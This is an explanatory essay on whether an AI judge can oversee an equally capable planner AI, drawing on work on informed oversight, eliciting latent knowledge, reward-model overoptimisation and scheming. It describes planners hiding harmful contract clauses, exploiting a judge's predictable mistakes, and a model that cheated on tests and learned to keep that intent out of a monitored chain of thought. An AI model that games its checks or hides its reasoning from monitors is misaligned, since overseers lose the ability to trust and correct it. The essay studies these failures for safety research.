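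The best reply on Wentworth's side is that you can stick to methods you understand when you make something, but when you check someone else's work, you have to deal with whatever methods they used. Anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano responds to this example by saying that a reviewer who can't follow a program can send it back and ask for another.

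The purchasing judge could do the same with contracts. The company would lose some good but unfamiliar deals, which it can probably afford. But a research laboratory that rejected every unfamiliar idea would lose most of what it wanted from its AI. The rule also works only when the judge knows that it hasn't understood, so a contract that only seems clear would still get through.

Christiano also distinguishes finding a flaw from confirming one. Someone hiding a flaw needs only one hiding place, while a reviewer has to search everywhere, but the flaw is usually easy to see once somebody points it out. He would therefore have AI systems point out flaws, an idea that debate between AIs builds on. But confirming ten flaws doesn't rule out an eleventh. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hard to confirm, so not having seen many is weak evidence that they are rare.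 Christiano responded that researchers can look for examples that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred. He added that the tricks in the entries he had seen from a contest for deceptive code were easy to recognise once pointed out.

The comparative claim, that judging a plan is easier than writing one, matters most for Byrnes's argument, and Leike and Christiano are probably right about it for most ordinary work. But the company needs a judge that catches the month-seven clause, and a judge could miss the clause even if catching it is easier than writing it. Wentworth's doubts therefore still apply, especially if the planner can choose where to put the clause.

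### Can a model check work it couldn't produce?

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure this in 2022. They compared how well a model could write an answer, tell good answers from bad ones (discrimination), and explain what was wrong with an answer (critique). If a model discriminates better than it writes, it can check work that is better than its own. If it discriminates better than it critiques, it detects flaws that it doesn't report. A judge with this second gap that reviews purchases might reject a contract without being able to say which clause was the problem.

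According to Leike, people found 50 per cent more flaws with the model's critiques, even though the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He thought this might be partly because the people weren't very careful. The gap between discrimination and critique was surprisingly small, but he was worried that it didn't shrink in larger models. The models are now four years out of date, so the work is mainly of interest for its method.

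A newer experiment comes closer to planning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a language model with about a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point on a map exactly once, using only the roads shown. The model could not produce a single correct route, even for the maps in its training data, yet it accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones.

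This is possible because of how such a model keeps score. An *implicit reward model* has no separate output for its verdicts. It rates an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

$$r(x,y)=\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to problem $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training raises the probability of a correct route from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$. Its score is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. An incorrect route whose probability hasn't changed scores 0. The model ranks the two routes correctly, but it would write the correct one only about once in a billion attempts.

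So even when one network does both jobs, learning to check doesn't require learning to produce. This is good evidence that a judge can assess some plans it couldn't write. But checking a route is like stepping through a classical plan. The model only has to check that each road exists and that no point appears twice, without considering why somebody wants to make the trip.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested stronger models on difficult open-ended mathematics. Three models wrote solutions, and human annotators marked each step as right or wrong. Each model then checked its own solutions. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, though the reverse was true on a few problems. The paper describes this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

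The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. A judge that approved every step would agree with the annotators only on the steps that were right, so its score would equal the model's success rate. Beating that rate shows only that the judge did better than approving everything. On a problem where 30 per cent of the steps were right, a judge that rejected everything would score 70 per cent. The useful measure is how far the models' scores exceed those of both strategies. The models were also checking their own work, so we can infer little about how well a weaker model would do.

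For questions of fact, whether a model is better at verifying answers than at producing them seems to depend on how much it has seen of each fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments with invented facts, which let researchers control this exposure. Models were reliably better at verifying the facts, but only within a certain range of exposure. An earlier evaluation of Qwen-2 on ordinary factual questions found no gap, which *The Future of Facts* attributes to the model having seen those facts so often that it was past that range. The paper also cites cases, on a different class of task, in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. A developer therefore can't measure the gap on familiar valve contracts and assume it will be the same for an unfamiliar kind of deal.

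### When the parts still need judgement

A plan that is too complicated to judge as a whole can be broken into smaller questions, but how well this works depends on the kind of questions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, for which experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus even though they can't say precisely what makes something a bus. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge, because training on human approval then teaches a system to repeat the mistakes that people don't notice.

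Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI discuss AI systems that do alignment research, and in particular the overall assessment of whether the next AI is safe. One part of that assessment might be deciding how relevant an experiment is, and even that is a matter of judgement on which experts disagree. Breaking up the task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. They write that it is an open question whether this holds for alignment research.

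The purchasing judge would have the same problem. It could split "Is this contract good for the company?" into questions about the price, the supplier's delivery record and the danger of depending on one supplier. The price is crisp. The delivery record is less crisp than it looks, because somebody has to decide whether a delay caused by a storm counts. The danger of dependence is fuzzy, and stays fuzzy when the judge divides it into how likely the supplier is to exploit its position and how badly this would hurt the company.

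Combining the answers is also hard, because the checks may share an error. Suppose the judge runs ten checks, each of which misses a bad contract 30 per cent of the time. If the checks fail independently, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if they all rely on one forecast of how the supplier will behave, and that forecast is badly wrong 5 per cent of the time, all ten can fail together that often. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that seem to show independently that an AI is safe but share an unnoticed assumption. They argue that existing methods for combining partial answers don't deal with this properly.

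Leike, now at Anthropic, agrees that fuzzy tasks remain unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that his team made little progress on the hard ones, even though its research on scalable oversight (another name for amplified oversight) focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning. He is still optimistic about automating alignment research, partly because researchers can measure progress in many areas of it and partly because they can let AI systems try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication works for experiments, but a company can't repeat a decision such as signing a contract to see how often it ends badly.

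A commenter on Leike's essay objected that fuzzy judgements run through all the work rather than coming in separate pieces that somebody can check. Even in work that seems clear-cut, such as writing code, the commenter said, a model makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot or which patterns to mention. If so, a judge can't concentrate its effort on a few difficult questions, because it doesn't know in advance where they are.

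Only some fuzzy judgments require planning, though. A judge can decide whether an email to a supplier is rude without any planning, but deciding how much it matters to have only one supplier does require it, because the judge has to imagine what the company will want to do next year and how depending on that supplier would get in the way.

### Which checks the company could give to a judge that can't plan

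A judge that can't plan could check whether each step is possible, whether the total stays within budget, whether the plan includes anything on a list of forbidden actions, and whether an email is polite. It can't work out how a supplier will respond, what an odd step is for, or what the finished plan makes possible, because those questions require it to imagine someone choosing actions to reach a goal.

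The company can move some questions from the second group to the first by writing rules, and each rule leaves its judge with less planning to do. For example, if the company requires every contract to let it leave at a month's notice, the judge only has to look for that clause, rather than imagine everything a supplier could do to a customer that couldn't leave. People did that planning in advance, when they worked out why the clause was needed.

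But rules cover only the dangers people have foreseen. If the only supplier of a part goes bankrupt and the planner proposes buying the supplier's factory, no rule will cover the proposal. Byrnes is right that the judge has to plan in cases like this. But it may not have to plan as well as the planner does, because it starts with a finished proposal and only has to find what is wrong with it.

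## Is equal intelligence enough when the planner knows more than the judge?

To find what is wrong with a proposal, the judge needs to know the facts that make it wrong, and the planner often knows more of them because it wrote the proposal. Suppose the purchasing planner has read a supplier's emails and worked out that the firm is close to bankruptcy. If neither the contract nor the summary mentions this, the judge can't learn it from them, however clever it is.

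Christiano called this the *informed oversight* problem, and the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor made it more precise in 2016, in Arbital's *Informed oversight*. The planner produces an output $y$, such as a plan, a report or a picture. Its true value is $U(y)$, and the judge gives it the score $B(y)$. The planner picks whatever gets the highest score, and the judge wants to set the scores so that the planner does its best to produce something of real value. In Taylor's version, the judge is smarter than the planner and $U$ is what the judge itself wants, so neither a lack of intelligence nor a bad goal can explain what goes wrong.

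### When the planner can predict the judge's mistakes

Taylor's scheme works if $B(y)$ is an *efficient estimate* of $U(y)$ relative to the planner, which means roughly that the planner can't predict the judge's errors. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\,U(y)-B(y)\,]=0$$

for every $y$ the planner might propose, where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the planner's expectation given everything it knows. The judge may be wrong about many plans, but the planner can't tell which ones, or in which direction. Most investors are in this position with share prices. They know that some shares are overpriced, but not which. A planner in this position can do no better than to take the judge's scores at face value, so going after a high score is the same as going after real value.

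Being right on average isn't enough to meet this condition. Suppose nine in ten suppliers of some part are sound. A contract with a sound supplier is worth 8 to the company, and a contract with one about to go bankrupt is worth −2. A judge that can't tell them apart should score the contract at 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7, and more intelligence wouldn't improve that score. The planner has read the emails, so it knows whether 7 is too low or much too high. If the only alternative is a safe contract worth 6, a planner that follows the score signs the riskier contract every time, and the company gets 7 on average. If the planner instead chose the safe contract whenever it knew the supplier was about to go bankrupt, the company would get 7.8 on average.

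That loss is modest and comes only from unused knowledge. The damage is greater when the planner can also create the hidden fact, for instance by accepting the month-seven increase to get a lower price now. If the judge misses the increase, it will score this contract above a better one.

### Sudoku, cat pictures and one-way functions

Taylor's examples show how the planner can know something that the judge can't easily work out. In one, the planner has to hand in a few filled squares of a sudoku grid that belong to some full solution, so it solves the whole puzzle and hands in part of its answer. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but if there are many solutions, its solution will usually differ from the planner's, so a mismatch doesn't show that the planner's squares are wrong. To check them, the judge would have to search for a solution that contains those squares.

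Another example uses a *one-way function* such as SHA-256, which a computer can run forwards in a fraction of a second but nobody knows how to run backwards. The planner has to hand in the function's output for some input that begins with 111, so it picks such an input and runs the function. If the rest of the input is 100 binary digits long, a judge that sees only the output may have to try about $10^{30}$ inputs to find the one the planner used, and as far as anyone knows, being smarter doesn't help much.

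In both examples the planner can settle the matter by handing over the full grid or the original input, which the judge can check in moments. A comment under the Arbital article points out that the judge can easily give the planner a reason to do this. The judge can refuse to reward squares that come without the rest of the grid.

Showing that something is absent is much harder for the planner. Taylor imagines a judge that wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. Anyone who knows where a message is can prove that a picture contains one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Since the judge can't tell which pictures are clean, it has to give them all the same score, so it either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward clean pictures. The one-way function example has a similar version, in which the planner must submit a string that *didn't* come from a short input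 beginning with 111. An honest planner would choose its string at random, but the judge can't tell a random string from a forbidden one. The judge could make the planner use a provably random method, but Taylor doesn't expect this to help with very different problems.

A purchasing planner can show how it arrived at a price. It can't show that it has no side arrangement with the supplier.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* retells Christiano's example of plagiarism. A planner with access to a large library has to write an original critical analysis. It finds an old book with a good argument and copies the argument in new words. The judge thinks the result is excellent, and would be right if it were original. To discover the copying, the judge would have to find that one book, but it has time to read only a small fraction of the library. The planner already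 knows which book it copied. Copying is also easier than writing an original analysis, so a judge that can't detect plagiarism will tend to train the planner to plagiarise.

### Getting the planner's knowledge to the judge

The obvious remedy is to let the judge read the planner's thoughts. Taylor agrees that this would work if it gave the judge all the planner's information, but the judge would need to understand something about how the planner's mind is organised. In the library, a list of the books the planner opened might be enough. But if the planner had memorised the book during training, the list wouldn't show it, and the judge would have to find the book in the network's weights. Today's judges come closest to such access by reading the planner's chain of thought, which leaves out anything the planner doesn't write down.

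Saunders suggests raising the penalty when detection is unlikely, a principle he takes from Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment. Let the library hold a million books, of which the judge reads 100 at random for each report, and let a plagiarised report earn 1 if nobody notices. The judge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading the right book. If the penalty is 10,000, the planner should expect plagiarism to earn

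$$0.9999 \times 1 - 0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = -0.0001,$$

which is slightly worse than nothing.

This deters a planner that knows it is copying and understands the odds. A planner that had to learn from experience would be penalized only about once in 10,000 copied reports. Saunders also considers a planner that isn't sure whether it has broken the rule, because its report may happen to resemble a book it has never seen. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the judge already knows such a book, the planner should expect to lose 10, ten times what the best report could earn. It would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, since fewer people have written about the blog post. Saunders proposes adjusting the penalty to the chance of detection in each case, but that chance is hard to know. The method also assumes that some piece of evidence exists, like the book, that would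 expose the planner if the judge looked at it.

Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the planner for explaining itself, by adding a bonus for an informative explanation to the judge's score. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes how this can fail. Suppose the judge gives a contract with a hidden price increase a score of 9. A full explanation would earn a bonus of 3 but lower the score to 2, so the planner would get 5 if it explained and 9 if it didn't.

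To fix this, Saunders has the judge score each action before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind. The judge then gives the bonus only for new information. The first time, the planner gets 9 for the contract and 3 for revealing the trick. The next time, the judge recognises the trick, scores the contract at 2 and gives no bonus. The planner gains nothing by saving the trick for later, because training treats each contract separately.

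This works only if an explanation also helps the judge with other contracts. Saunders adds that training would be difficult, because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once, and that the planner might learn to carry out a trick well before it could explain it. During that time, nobody could tell that anything was wrong. The scheme also rewards the planner for inventing new tricks, so a company would want to try it only on practice contracts.

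### A judge that has nothing to learn from the planner

Christiano also had a more ambitious idea, which was to require a judge so well informed that the planner's beliefs have nothing useful to add to its own. He calls this *epistemic dominance* in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Write $\mathbb{E}_J[X]$ for the judge's estimate of some quantity $X$, such as next year's valve price, $\mathbb{E}_P[X]$ for the planner's estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the company's own expectations. In the company's eyes, the judge dominates the planner if

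$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_J,\mathbb{E}_P)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_J[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_J,\mathbb{E}_P)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$, where $\Phi$ can be any reasonably simple fact about what the judge and the planner believe.

For instance, suppose the company learns that the judge expects a valve to cost 12 euros next year and the planner expects 20. If the judge dominates, the company still expects about 12. But if the company would raise its estimate, perhaps because it suspects the planner has noticed something in the contract, the judge doesn't dominate.

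A dominant judge can still make mistakes, but the company has no reason to expect the planner to do better. In the comments, Christiano gives the example of a planner that designs a computer with a backdoor that could let an attacker take it over. If the backdoor will work, a dominant judge knows about it. The planner can still get lucky if it relies on an assumption that the judge considers silly but that turns out to be true.

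Christiano calls a way of building judges *ascription universal* if it can produce a dominant judge for any planner. He is mainly interested in judges only slightly more powerful than the planner, and in the practical versions, the judges can inspect the planner's workings or train alongside it. So even this hopeful proposal requires more than equal intelligence, because the judge also needs slightly more power and a great deal of access to the planner.

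The definition also requires the judge to be honest. Christiano allows any reasonable method of finding out what the planner believes, including inferring it from what the planner does, but he finds out what the judge believes simply by asking it. A judge that knew about the month-seven increase and kept quiet would therefore fail the test, just as if it hadn't known. Dominance is therefore a good thing for the company to want, but a judge can't achieve it through knowledge alone, and Byrnes's doubts about a powerful judge's motives apply in full.

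How hard a planner is to dominate depends on how it thinks. If it reasons from rules of thumb, such as "suppliers who stop answering emails are in trouble", the judge can test the rules against the same past records and then follow the reasoning. If it simulates a room atom by atom, the judge has to work out which atoms are Alice and which are Bob before it can say what either is doing. Christiano worries most about methods that a search found because they predict well, and that may have no understandable argument behind them. The judge can see that such a method works without being able to tell what else it implies about the world. He thought none of his practical versions was likely to be universal without some further idea.

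### The diamond and the camera

Giving the judge full access to the planner's knowledge might not solve all this. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI called SmartVault that guards a diamond. Its predictor uses past camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and a search picks the actions whose footage they would rate highest. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might lead to footage of a safe diamond only because a thief will have put a fake screen in front of the camera.

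The predictor must in some sense represent the screen, or it couldn't have predicted the footage correctly. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The Supervisor AI that Christiano later described to Alfour is much the same.

People train the reporter on cases where any tampering is obvious, so they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about where the diamond is and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that.

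| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Theft | No | No |
| A thief puts up a screen and takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only on the theft behind the screen, and people can't use that case for training because they don't know it happened. If it got into the training data anyway, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the simulator.

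None of this requires the reporter to have bad goals or wish to deceive. It learns to give the answers its teachers would give because training rewards them. An AI judge could replace the human teachers, but then the reporter might learn to say what the judge would believe. A more capable judge would detect more of the screens, so the two kinds of reporter would disagree less often, but still wherever the judge lacked the facts.

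Christiano and colleagues consider a proposal that shows why equal intelligence helps so little here. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then says truthfully what happened. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer of similar intelligence thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that all is well. The operator needs only one weakness that works, but the observer has to think of the same one. If people think of weaknesses at random, an observer who thinks of three has a 3 per cent chance of doing so.

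Training on the operator's truthful answers would penalise a reporter that copies the observer. But the reporter could learn to check for all 100 weaknesses, as an extremely thorough person would, and its answers in training would be as good as the translator's. It would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as corrupting the camera's memory through some property of its transistors. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that this would keep up with what a network learns from training to predict. For example, a system that predicts how a protein folds may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way.

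They also looked for a feature of the human simulator that training could penalise. The simulator needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions, so a preference for simple reporters might rule it out. But translation could be more complicated still if the predictor describes the world in terms very unlike ours. They found a preference for fast reporters more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though they could not show this would be enough. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator gives different answers about events that look identical on camera. But a bad reporter could earn the same reward by making its answers partly random.

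These counterexamples don't show how likely the failures are. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible case of failure, because they want one that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. A company could partly test this by asking the reporter about old contracts whose outcome only the company knows, but it couldn't test the reporter on tricks that nobody has discovered.

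More recently, Bowkis and colleagues have argued that training concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 60. If training removes 57 of those 60, the agent makes only 43 mistakes, but the share that reviewers notice falls from 60 per cent to 7 per cent, or 3 mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to look different from human ones. An AI judge might recognise them better than a person would, but if it shares the agent's weights or training data, it is also more likely to make the same mistakes.

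### Yampolskiy's claim that no agent could do it

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, makes the much stronger claim that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI, even with another AI as the monitor. His definition of *monitorability* is more demanding than UK AISI's. He means the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show, so that somebody can intervene before it shows them.

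Some of Yampolskiy's arguments apply only to human monitors. He points out that people react more slowly than AI systems and struggle to follow these systems as they grow more complex. An AI judge can run as fast as the planner, and if it is equally capable, it can follow the same kind of reasoning when it has the same information. Others apply to any monitor. New behaviour can emerge from the interaction of parts that all seem safe, and a judge may fail to foresee it however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results by Leeuwen and Wiedermann on whether an observer can always tell from a robot's program that the robot will always obey a given set of rules.

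A judge can be useful without meeting either standard. It can send back any program it can't follow, as Christiano suggested. The purchasing judge has to assess only the contract in front of it, not predict every ability the planner might develop, and the company can decide how many wrong verdicts it can tolerate. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger if the planner could do something irreversible the first time it uses a new ability, because the company couldn't have learned of that ability from an earlier case.

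## Can a judge withstand a search for plans it will approve?

The number of wrong verdicts the company can tolerate depends on which plans reach the judge. A judge that approved one harmful plan in 1,000 would do well on plans chosen at random. But a planner keeps revising a plan until its score stops rising, and if the judge's approval is part of that score, the revisions favour whatever the judge overrates. The judge will therefore be wrong about more of the final plans than the initial ones.

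### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose the planner can think of 1,000 harmful contracts, and the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving each one, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63,$$

or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 harmful contracts, it is about 99 per cent. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes only forces the planner to try ten times as many contracts.

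The judge's mistakes can also make up a large share of the plans it approves. Suppose the planner finds 10,000 contracts that seem to cut the valve bill by a fifth, but only 10 do, because the rest have hidden costs. The judge approves all 10 good contracts and about 10 of the 9,990 bad ones. It has judged about 99.9 per cent of the contracts correctly, but about half of those it approves will hurt the company.

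These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. A judge that never opens maintenance agreements will miss every cost hidden in one, but it may catch a thousand rewordings of a contract that states the cost on its first page. If the 1,000 contracts are ten ideas, each worded a hundred ways, and the judge treats all rewordings of an idea alike, the chance that a harmful one gets through falls to about 1 per cent. But a planner that finds a gap can use it again every month.

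The planner needs far fewer attempts if it can predict the judge. If it has found an area where the judge approves one harmful contract in ten, 22 attempts give it a 90 per cent chance of getting one approved, compared with about 2,300 attempts at the original error rate. If it can predict every verdict, it needs only one attempt. The company can limit how many plans the planner submits and treat a long run of rejections as a warning. But the company can't easily limit a search that the planner runs internally against its own model of the judge, and a planner that is a copy of the judge may have a very good model from the start.

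### The optimiser's curse

Selecting the plan a judge rates highest causes trouble even when nobody hides anything. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because the chosen option tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

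Suppose every valve contract would save 10,000 euros, and the judge's estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 2,000 euros. On average, the highest of three estimates will be about 11,700 euros, and the highest of 1,000 will be about 16,500. So the judge tends to overestimate the savings from its top-rated contract by more as the planner searches through more contracts.

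Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what such options are usually worth, and to pull the noisier ones back further. If the true savings also vary, with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, the judge should believe only

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2+2000^2}=\frac{1}{5}$$

of the amount by which an estimate exceeds 10,000. It would then expect the 16,500-euro contract to save about 11,300.

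This corrects the forecast, but it doesn't change the ranking if all the estimates are equally noisy. It matters more when some contracts are harder to assess than others. A commenter on Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) says that professional statisticians solved this problem decades ago, and suggests subtracting five standard deviations from each estimate as a rule of thumb. An exotic contract that seems to save 16,500 euros, with a standard deviation of 2,000, would then score 6,500 and lose to a familiar one that saves 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which scores 7,500. The judge would also have a reason to investigate the exotic contract, since better information would reduce the penalty.

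This correction works only if the judge estimates its own uncertainty accurately. If it has misread a clause, it may be confident and wrong. The alignment researcher Alex Turner points out that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the correction, including any cases where the judge overestimates its own accuracy.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too slow and expensive to collect, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers to score highly with the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first,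 then levelled off and fell.

When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the small model liked best, the true score roughly followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The number $\alpha$ reflects how much a little optimisation helps, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that benefit as $d$ grows. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the peak is at picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more than that makes the chosen answer worse.

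Larger reward models reached a higher peak and withstood more optimisation, so size helps a judge. The larger of the two language models being optimised didn't over-optimise noticeably more than the smaller one, which is mildly encouraging for equally capable judges. However, those language models weren't planning around the reward model, and only came across its mistakes by trial and error.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a setup closer to a planner facing a judge. Their model was learning to write programs, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, which a monitor could read. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped stating its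 intention in the chain of thought.

### Turner's two children

Turner thinks it is a mistake to build an agent that wants high ratings. He imagines a mother whose son neglects his schoolwork and who can change what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well.

At first, both versions of the boy act alike. Then the second one realises that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the teacher. He starts to work a little less and spend more time around him. As the boy gets cleverer, he works out how his mother rates plans and finds that some absurd act, such as scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, would get him a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy has no reason to look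 for such an act, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

Turner's argument is about what an agent wants, regardless of how its developers trained it. He objects to a planner whose main aim is the judge's rating itself and that has a huge range of plans to choose from. He doesn't object here to using a judge in training if the planner ends up wanting good contracts, or to a planner that thinks of five contracts and picks the one that seems best.

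Turner also doubts that making the judge smarter along with the planner would help. A planner that knows how the judge rates plans, and wants only a high rating, is unlikely to do best by submitting an honest plan, even if checking a plan is usually easier than writing one. He personally estimated about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about a 90 per cent chance even if the judge is somewhat smarter.

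One critic replied that an agent with its own values, like the first boy, has a similar problem. Suppose an AI values diamonds and discovers a cheaper way to make them that adds impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for cheaper methods will keep finding stones that meet its own standard but not ours. Depending on the agent, people have to get either the evaluator or the values right. The critic added that an evaluator lets people leave some questions open, since it can favour plans that give them time to think.

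Another commenter defended Turner, arguing that an AI that values diamonds will use its intelligence to protect its idea of a diamond, while an AI that values the rating will look for mistakes in the rating. This difference is real, but it helps only a developer who can choose which AI to build, and the company wanted a judge because it couldn't be sure what its planner valued.

### Why mild training works

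Developers do train language models against reward models, and the results are usually sensible. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains this by how mild the training is. Developers often include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}$.

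If $\kappa$ is 1, an answer that scores 10 points more than the usual ones becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to them. That is enough to make an occasional good behavior regular. But a bizarre answer with the same 10-point advantage, which the original model would give once in a trillion attempts, will still appear only about once in 45 million.

Byrnes calls this mildness "load-bearing". Mild training is enough for language models because they get most of their ability from human text. A brain-like AGI would start without that ability, so mild training would never teach it to do anything impressive. Developers would have to optimise much harder, and would then run into the judge's mistakes.

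Byrnes also considers the objection that optimising a language model too hard against a reward model makes it less capable rather than more dangerous. The model may, for example, just repeat one word over and over. He answers that this happens because the reinforcement learning used on language models isn't what makes them capable. If a learning method could produce agents that carry out new, long-term plans on the first try, a flawed reward would produce a capable agent with strange goals.

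A commenter on Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) thinks bad scoring might hold back capabilities too. If AI researchers learned to produce papers and code that only looked good, progress would stall until somebody fixed the scoring. Byrnes replies that people can wait to give the reward until they see that the work succeeded. If they ask an AI to make money, for example, they can check the bank account first. He doesn't think this would work for alignment research, because people can find a wrong argument convincing and never discover the mistake. The purchasing company could similarly withhold the reward until month eight, but the reward would then account only for costs that had appeared by that time.

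### Doing no wrong and not getting caught

Byrnes worries that a planner may learn only to avoid getting caught. This worry applies to nearly all the reward functions developers use, because these functions depend only on an AI's visible actions and the state of the world. He calls such functions *behaviorist*.

Suppose the planner gets 100 chances to cheat during training, and the judge would catch it on 95 of them. The planner gains 1 point each time it cheats and the judge misses it, loses 1 point each time the judge catches it, and gets 0 points for being honest.

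| What the planner does | Points |
|---|---|
| Never cheats | 0 |
| Always cheats | −90 |
| Cheats only when the judge will miss it | 5 |

The third planner scores best. A better judge would reduce its advantage, but only a perfect judge would remove it. Some people hope that training will favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. Byrnes doubts this, since an AI can learn from playing *Pac-Man* that ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue.

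A commenter objected that the judge doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the planner can't systematically exploit it. The arithmetic supports this, because a planner that can't tell which five chances are safe loses 0.9 points on average each time it tries to cheat, so it does better by being honest. Jessica Taylor states the same condition, that the planner can't predict the judge's mistakes. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumes the hostile AI has perfect abilities but the helpful ones have flaws.

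Byrnes replies that his claim is about what the planner wants, not what it will get away with. He expects it to break rules in small ways that nobody notices, find this rewarding, and generalise, like a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and then wants to go to outer space. He argues that testing the planner with fake opportunities to cheat wouldn't fix this, just as a prisoner punished for failed escapes still wants to get out, and would if a riot left the gates open.

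The prisoner example illustrates well why punishment may not remove a desire, but the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him. The dispute is about whether training gives a planner such a desire. A language model that starts with decent habits may be quite unlike the prisoner, and Byrnes himself thinks today's models mostly aren't scheming.

Christiano had suggested using a reward function that gets smarter alongside the AI being trained. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful AI from drifting too far towards bad behaviour, but maintains that they would still miss some of it. He adds that the assistants would be scheming too if nobody had solved the problem for them.

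Letting the judge see the planner's thoughts may not be enough either. Another commenter pointed out that the planner could learn to fake internal signs of sincerity, much as Baker's model learned to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought.

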